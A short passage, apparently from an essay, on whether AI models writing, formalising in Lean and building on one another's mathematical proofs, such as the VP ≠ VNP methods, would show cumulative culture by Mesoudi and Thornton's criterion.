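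Mathematics may provide such a test outside the laboratory, since models can already write proofs, translate them into Lean and review one another's work. The methods in the VP ≠ VNP proofs are now public, and Gur thinks they will be useful for studying other hard problems. If a later model proves a result that depends on these methods, and another model builds on that result, AI systems will have met Mesoudi and Thornton's criterion of functional dependence. Human mathematicians will be reading and extending the same proofs, so it may be hard to separate cumulative culture among AI systems from that of humans.
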